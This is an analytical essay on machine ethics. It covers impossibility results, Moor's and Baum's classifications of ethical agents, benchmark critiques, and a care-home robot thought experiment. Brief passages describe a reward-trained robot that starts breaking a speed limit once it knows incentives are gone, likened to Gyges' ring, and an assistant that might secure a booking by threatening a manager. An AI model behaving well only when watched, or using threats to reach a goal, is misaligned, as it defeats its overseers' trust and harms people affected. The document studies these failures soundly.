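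The robot can greatly reduce the work by recording the best result for each combination of residents already visited and current room. With 20 residents there are about 21 million combinations, which is manageable, but with 60 there are about 7 × 10¹⁹. The method raises the number of residents the robot can handle but doesn't remove the limit.

The robot can still make an acceptable decision. It can check whether a proposed order meets every deadline in one pass through the list, even with 60 residents, and visiting the most urgent cases first may well produce an order that passes. If it does, the robot has kept its norms without knowing whether the order was the best possible. A night nurse with 60 residents couldn't calculate the best order either. Keeping the norms in this way isn't enough to meet the strict definition of an ethical policy.

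## Judging what an impossibility result shows about machine ethics

The implications of an impossibility result for machine ethics depend on which aim it puts in doubt. For example, a care-home robot can fail to find the best order of visits and still meet every deadline.

### Four aims that a proof might threaten

Someone who wants an ethical machine may want any of these:

1. *Acceptable behaviour in a chosen setting.* The robot does nothing wrong in this care home.
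2. *Acceptable behaviour everywhere.* The robot does nothing wrong in any setting it might enter.
3. *Explicit ethical reasoning.* The robot works out what to do from moral considerations that it represents internally.
4. *Full moral agency.* The robot is a moral agent in the way that an adult human is.

The philosopher James Moor published the best-known classification of ethical machines in 2006, and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007):

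| Kind of agent | What makes it one | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in ethical considerations, usually safety | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information and decides what to do, even when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
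| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

An agent that bins litter because the reward makes this its best policy is probably an implicit ethical agent. Its designer thought about civility, but the agent only compares totals, and a total of 2.29 doesn't show which part came from ethics. Moor thinks research should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ones are too ambitious for now and implicit ones too modest. He concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a small step to implicit agents, a much bigger one to explicit agents and a huge gulf before full ones.

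Moor's classification mostly concerns what happens inside the agent. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, grades agents by the range of contexts in which they meet a chosen moral standard. A *perfectly* ethical agent meets it in every context its designers intend it for, and a *reasonably* ethical agent meets it in every intended context the designers can foresee. A *sufficiently* ethical agent meets it often enough in a wide enough range of foreseeable contexts.

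*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes two research fields by their aims. Machine ethics tries to build ethical theories into machines so that they can make ethical decisions, while AI alignment tries to make machines behave as people intend and often takes its values from human consensus. The paper uses the term *functional morality* for agents that can notice morally important situations and make acceptable choices without being full moral agents. But Vishwanath and Slavkovik think an ethical machine should also deliberate about dilemmas, improve on its past decisions and explain itself. They call the litter game a good starting point, though an agent that played it perfectly would do none of these things.

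A proof that no robot can behave acceptably in the care home defeats both aims about behaviour, because behaving acceptably everywhere includes behaving acceptably there. A proof about some other building defeats only the aim of behaving acceptably everywhere. Neither proof rules out explicit reasoning, because a robot can reason carefully about its norms and still have to break one when Ben's alarm sounds. Proving that no machine can always act rightly also wouldn't prove that no machine can be a full moral agent, since adults are Moor's main example of full ethical agents and they often do wrong.

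### Four questions to ask of any impossibility result

An impossibility result may concern one environment, every environment or every program, and the order of its quantifiers matters. Suppose three inspectors each examine the same three robots, and each inspector misjudges a different one. No inspector is right about every robot, but it doesn't follow that there is a robot nobody can judge correctly, because two inspectors are right about each one.

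A reader can find out which premises a proof depends on by removing them one at a time and checking whether the proof still holds. Habib and colleagues' proof, for example, requires a context in which no action is acceptable to every group, which is a stronger condition than the disagreement they assume.

If the premises of an impossibility result also hold for humans, the result doesn't reveal a difference between people and machines. A critic can still hold machines to a higher standard. In Baum's example, an air traffic controller who makes mistakes after too many hours on duty may have an excuse, but Baum thinks engineered systems shouldn't get the same allowance. That is a good reason to demand fewer mistakes from a machine, but not to demand something impossible.

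A reader can test whether an impossibility result also rules out a weaker aim by replacing "everywhere" with "in this building", or "every program" with "this program", and checking whether the proof still applies.

Two results from earlier sections rule out different things. In the care home without chairs, no policy can keep both norms, and in any finite environment, no Markov reward can make a fair lottery the agent's only best policy.

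*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) presents a result about all programs. In its example, an engineer with a bad record supplies the software for a railway switch, along with the source code. The software might one day send a trolley onto a track where people are working. Everything is deterministic and nothing is secret, so there is a right answer about whether to trust the software, but the paper claims that a computer cannot recognise it. This is false for any single piece of software, because either a program that always prints "trust it" or one that always prints "don't" will be right. The impossibility, which is related to the halting problem, only arises when one checker has to be right about all possible software.

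| | Ada's walk and Ben's alarm | The fair lottery | The railway software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifies over | One environment and every policy in it | Every finite environment and every Markov reward | Every program that might control the switch |
| Premise that does the work | The robot cannot leave Ada safely in time | The agent maximises expected reward and randomises internally | One checker must be right about every program |
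| Does it hold for humans? | Yes, a nurse would have the same problem | Only for people who maximise a reward in this way | Yes, if people check code by a fixed procedure |
| What falls | Acceptable behaviour everywhere | One method of getting a fair lottery | Recognising the right choice in every possible case |
| What survives | Acceptable behaviour in a home with chairs | Tossing a coin that the state records | Using software simple enough to check |

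None of these results rules out explicit reasoning or full moral agency. The lottery result doesn't even rule out fair behaviour, because it limits only what a designer can achieve with rewards.

Baum cites a broader argument by Marcus Arvan that tests alone may never establish that a system without transparent moral reasoning is robustly ethical. The argument depends on the premise that the evidence comes only from tests. This premise also holds for people, since a care home hires nurses based on references and observation. A weaker aim is still achievable, because a designer with a finite model and a policy stored as a table can check every state the agent will reach in that model.

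Baum concludes that reinforcement learners need explicit moral reasoning wherever ethical robustness is essential. Readable rules would give the designer more evidence than tests do. But someone would still need tests to establish that the rules control the robot and that it recognises the situations they apply to.

### Whether known limits defeat the project

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites Miles Brundage's critique *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it can't guarantee such behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

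This argument counts only against the aim of guaranteeing acceptable behaviour in every situation. Its premises about limited time and information also hold for people, such as a nurse working at night. Brundage himself accepts that the weaker aim of making ethical behaviour more likely is achievable.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) replies that building machines for a single domain eases some limits of this kind, such as too little knowledge or computing power for the situation. A robot that only turns patients in bed needs to know much less than one that runs the night shift. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) points out that every ethical theory has bugs, but so does any other set of instructions for a machine. This is a good reply to someone who would build the robot without ethics, but not to someone who wouldn't build it at all.

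Moor considered the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics. He replied that even if there isn't one, people still manage to make good decisions, and a robot might use a similar procedure. He thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense. Language models have weakened that objection since 2007, though a robot can still misread an unusual situation.

Brundage also argues that solving machine ethics technically wouldn't be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. In one of Baum's examples, two countries fight a war for economic gain, using robots that follow every rule of war almost flawlessly. The robots' good conduct doesn't justify the war. But this only shows that society needs more than well-behaved machines.

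In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) ask why anybody should build machines that reason morally. They find the usual reasons unconvincing and conclude that commercial development should stop until machine ethicists provide better ones. They leave open whether machines could reason morally, so their argument is not an impossibility result.

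Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people is in such a situation all day, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the operator, who makes the decision. If a machine is dangerous, they recommend the usual remedies of adding safety features, like the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone, or restricting where people use the machine.

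Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety features aren't enough in three kinds of case:

- doing nothing would allow harm, as when somebody falls into a river
- protecting one person would endanger another
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine

If there is also no time to consult a person, as when a self-driving car is about to crash, they think the machine has to make the moral decision itself.

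This doesn't quite follow, because people can make the decision beforehand. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. They classify it as a simple explicit ethical agent. But if the manufacturer programmed the same rule without mentioning happiness, the car would hit the same people. Their argument is more convincing for situations that nobody foresaw, where there may be no suitable rule.

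Formosa and Ryan also object that restricting the context can have serious drawbacks. Robbins has suggested keeping self-driving cars in zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. They reply that people outside those zones would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that people or animals could still get into the zones. In a care home, by contrast, putting chairs in the corridor has very few drawbacks.

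Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a case against explicit ethical reasoning as a commercial goal, but not against designing environments so that good behaviour is an agent's best policy. Doing this in one building is close to what they recommend.

### The argument that no benchmark of ethics is possible

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark combines a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers, so it needs correct answers. Their argument has three parts:

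1. Researchers often use moral dilemmas as test cases, but philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer. The Moral Machine Experiment asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. A car that scored well on that data would match average opinion, which may be wrong.
2. Correct answers require moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Emotivists, for example, think that moral claims express attitudes, and error theorists think that all moral claims are false.
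3. Even if there are moral facts, the world contains too many rare situations for any set of test cases to cover.

The point about dilemmas is right, but a benchmark can use other cases. As Formosa and Ryan note, all plausible ethical theories agree that killing people purely for fun is wrong. The point about moral facts shows only that a benchmark is impossible if there are no moral facts, and LaCroix and Luccioni don't claim to settle whether there are any. To conclude that a benchmark is impossible even if there are, they need the point about rare situations.

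No test can certify that a robot will behave well everywhere, but this result proves less than its proponents claim. A test can still identify some robots that behave badly, just as a driving test identifies people who can't brake even though it can't include every situation on the road.

Researchers can still pursue the weaker aim of measuring how well a system meets a stated standard in a stated setting. In the litter game, for example, the share of litter that ends up in a bin measures civility as Rodríguez Soto defines it. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean. Talking about values doesn't solve the problem of rare situations, though, because a robot can violate the care home's own values in a situation that nobody tested.

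Higher scores on some machine-ethics benchmarks may also show only that models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on one such benchmark correlated strongly with models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them, while scores on others correlated only weakly.

Moor would also ask the robot to justify its decisions, and would compare its justifications with those of good human decision-makers. This gives people more to assess than a score does. But a robot might give an excellent justification that had nothing to do with why it acted.

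### Whether good behaviour counts if it pays

Some critics have the opposite worry. An agent in an ethical environment behaves well because doing so earns the most reward, and they doubt that this counts as ethical.

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a ring that can make him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because people are just only when they can't get away with injustice.

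Socrates answers that justice is good for the just person's own soul, with or without the ring. In this report's terms, he places the reward inside the agent, where it doesn't depend on what anyone else can see, and a designer who controls only the environment can't do that.

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. The customers get honest service, but honesty is also good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not *from* duty, so his honesty has no moral worth. Kant says the same about people who help others because they enjoy it, so giving a robot a taste for kindness wouldn't satisfy him either.

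Moor draws a similar distinction between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics, and thinks that explicit ethical agents could act from ethics. He also asks why a robot would need a weak nature to overcome, when engineers could build it to be more like an angel. Agents in ethical environments differ from such a robot because their individual objective still gives them a reason to act unethically, though the ethical reward outweighs it.

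*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes the objection from virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Virtuous people act for the right reasons, and an agent's behaviour may reveal nothing about its reasons. The paper holds that artificial agents can't act for the right reasons because they lack conscious experience.

Others reply that machine ethics can aim at conduct and leave motives aside. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Beavers counts anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined" as a moral agent, and treats responsible moral agents separately. *Moral zombies* considers the similar view that being a moral agent is nothing more than acting like one. Its first answer is that we may never build a machine whose behaviour is fully equivalent to a human moral agent's.

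Moor also describes a "bright-line" argument, which consists of one or both of two claims. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, and the second is that no machine can become a full ethical agent. Together they imply that no machine can be an ethical agent. This conclusion depends mostly on the first claim, which is largely a decision about how to use the word "ethical". Someone who accepts both claims can still want a robot that doesn't hurt Ada. Moor compares ethics with chess, which a computer can play without being conscious.

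The objection from motive therefore threatens the aim of full moral agency, and the aim of explicit reasoning if that means acting from duty, but not the two aims about behaviour. If the robot turns Ben in bed every night, it protects him from bedsores whatever its reasons.

Baum thinks that ethical alignment requires the right reasons, and he distinguishes the outcome of a task from its execution. In his example, an assistant program books the restaurant table its owner wanted, but may have done so by threatening the manager. The example shows that a good outcome isn't enough. But a threat is something the program does, so the designer can prohibit it without mentioning motives.

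Motives matter more in practice when circumstances change. A shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business may start cheating once customers can no longer compare prices. Baum similarly says that agents that learn acceptable behaviour from rewards are fragile when they face novelty, ambiguity or conflict.

### What happens when the incentives stop

Suppose a care-home robot can obey the corridor speed limit, which earns no individual reward, or break it, which earns 5. The designer adds an incentive of 7, either as a bonus for obeying or as a penalty for speeding. With the bonus, obeying is worth 7 and speeding 5. With the penalty, obeying is worth 0 and speeding −2.

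The robot then moves to a warehouse with the same speed limit but no ethical rewards. Each trip is a separate decision. If the robot is still learning, after each trip it moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the reward it received.

| Robot in the warehouse | Trained with the bonus | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No longer learns | Never speeds | Never speeds |
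| Learns, but always takes the action it rates higher | Starts speeding after 4 trips | Never speeds |
| Learns, and picks an action at random on 10% of trips | Usually speeds after about 4 trips | Usually speeds after about 80 trips |
| Plans ahead and knows that the incentives have gone | Speeds at once | Speeds at once |

With the bonus, each unrewarded trip lowers the estimate for obeying, from 7 to 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 and then 4.6, which is below the estimate of 5 for speeding. A bonus of 70 would only delay this until the 26th trip.

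With the penalty, the robot has to speed to discover that speeding is no longer penalised, so it won't find out if it never experiments. If it picks at random on 10% of trips, it speeds on about 5% of all trips, and four such trips are enough to raise its estimate for speeding above 0.

The robot that plans ahead is the most like the shepherd with the ring, because it understands its situation best and so changes its behaviour fastest.

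Passing this test doesn't show that a robot acts from duty. The robot that no longer learns passes only because it can't respond to the change. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, so a designer watching a robot is unlikely to be certain of its motives. The test shows whether good behaviour lasts, which is what matters to the people in the warehouse, although most people would also fail it if Glaucon is right.

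Explicit rules might help, because a rule such as "keep to the limit near people" isn't stated in terms of reward. Dargasz's reason-following agent has rules like this, but it updates them when its moral judge corrects it, so a warehouse manager acting as the judge could teach it to hurry. The robot may also fail to apply a rule between warehouse shelves if the designer wrote the rule for corridors.

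The theorem about ethical weights covers only the environment for which the designer calculated the weight. Before the robot moves elsewhere, the designer should either make sure the new environment has suitable incentives or switch off learning and test the fixed policy there. If neither is possible, the robot should stay where it is.

### What to conclude from a failed test

A failed test shows that a particular combination of requirement, situation, reward and agent doesn't work. The designer then has to decide which to change.

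*Changing the requirement* makes sense if the requirement would also be wrong for a person doing the same job. The survey agent's norm against waiting quietly is a good candidate for change. Deleting the norm about alarms would also make the care home pass the existence test, but Ben would wait just as long.

A requirement can also be too demanding. In another of Baum's examples, everyone accepts the same moral theory, and a robot following it goes out to do a family's shopping and never returns, because under the theory it should help the world's poorest people instead. The strict definition of an ethical policy would have the same effect if the designer praised such help. This is another reason to require only a minimum of optional good deeds.

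*Changing the situation* can help if no available policy is good enough, or if the designer can't tell good conduct from bad. This may mean adding chairs, recording promises in the state or installing better sensors. It can also help when the designer can't offer a large enough incentive. For example, if a robot gains 5 from speeding and the largest possible fine is 4, the fine is too small to deter it. Longer gaps between the robot's tasks might reduce that gain to 3, and the fine would then work if the designer detects every breach.

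The designer should change the reward if an ethical policy exists and the relevant conduct is observable, but the agent gets more reward by behaving badly. The reward may give too little weight to ethical conduct, or the designer may be rewarding two robots jointly when it could reward each separately.

*Changing the agent* makes sense if its best policy is already ethical but it hasn't learned that policy, or if it will have to work where the incentives don't apply. The designer may need a different learning algorithm, a fixed policy or explicit rules. The designer can't make these changes if the agent belongs to someone else who won't change it.

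Not deploying the agent is the right choice if the remaining failures would be worse than managing without it, or if they could be serious and nobody can estimate how often they would happen. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right about the burden of proof here, so the care home has to show that the robot is good enough, rather than leaving residents to show that it isn't.

Even an agent that passes every test may be unsuitable for the job. Moor gives the example of a robot competent to decide what someone should eat at her next meal, but she may still want to decide for herself.
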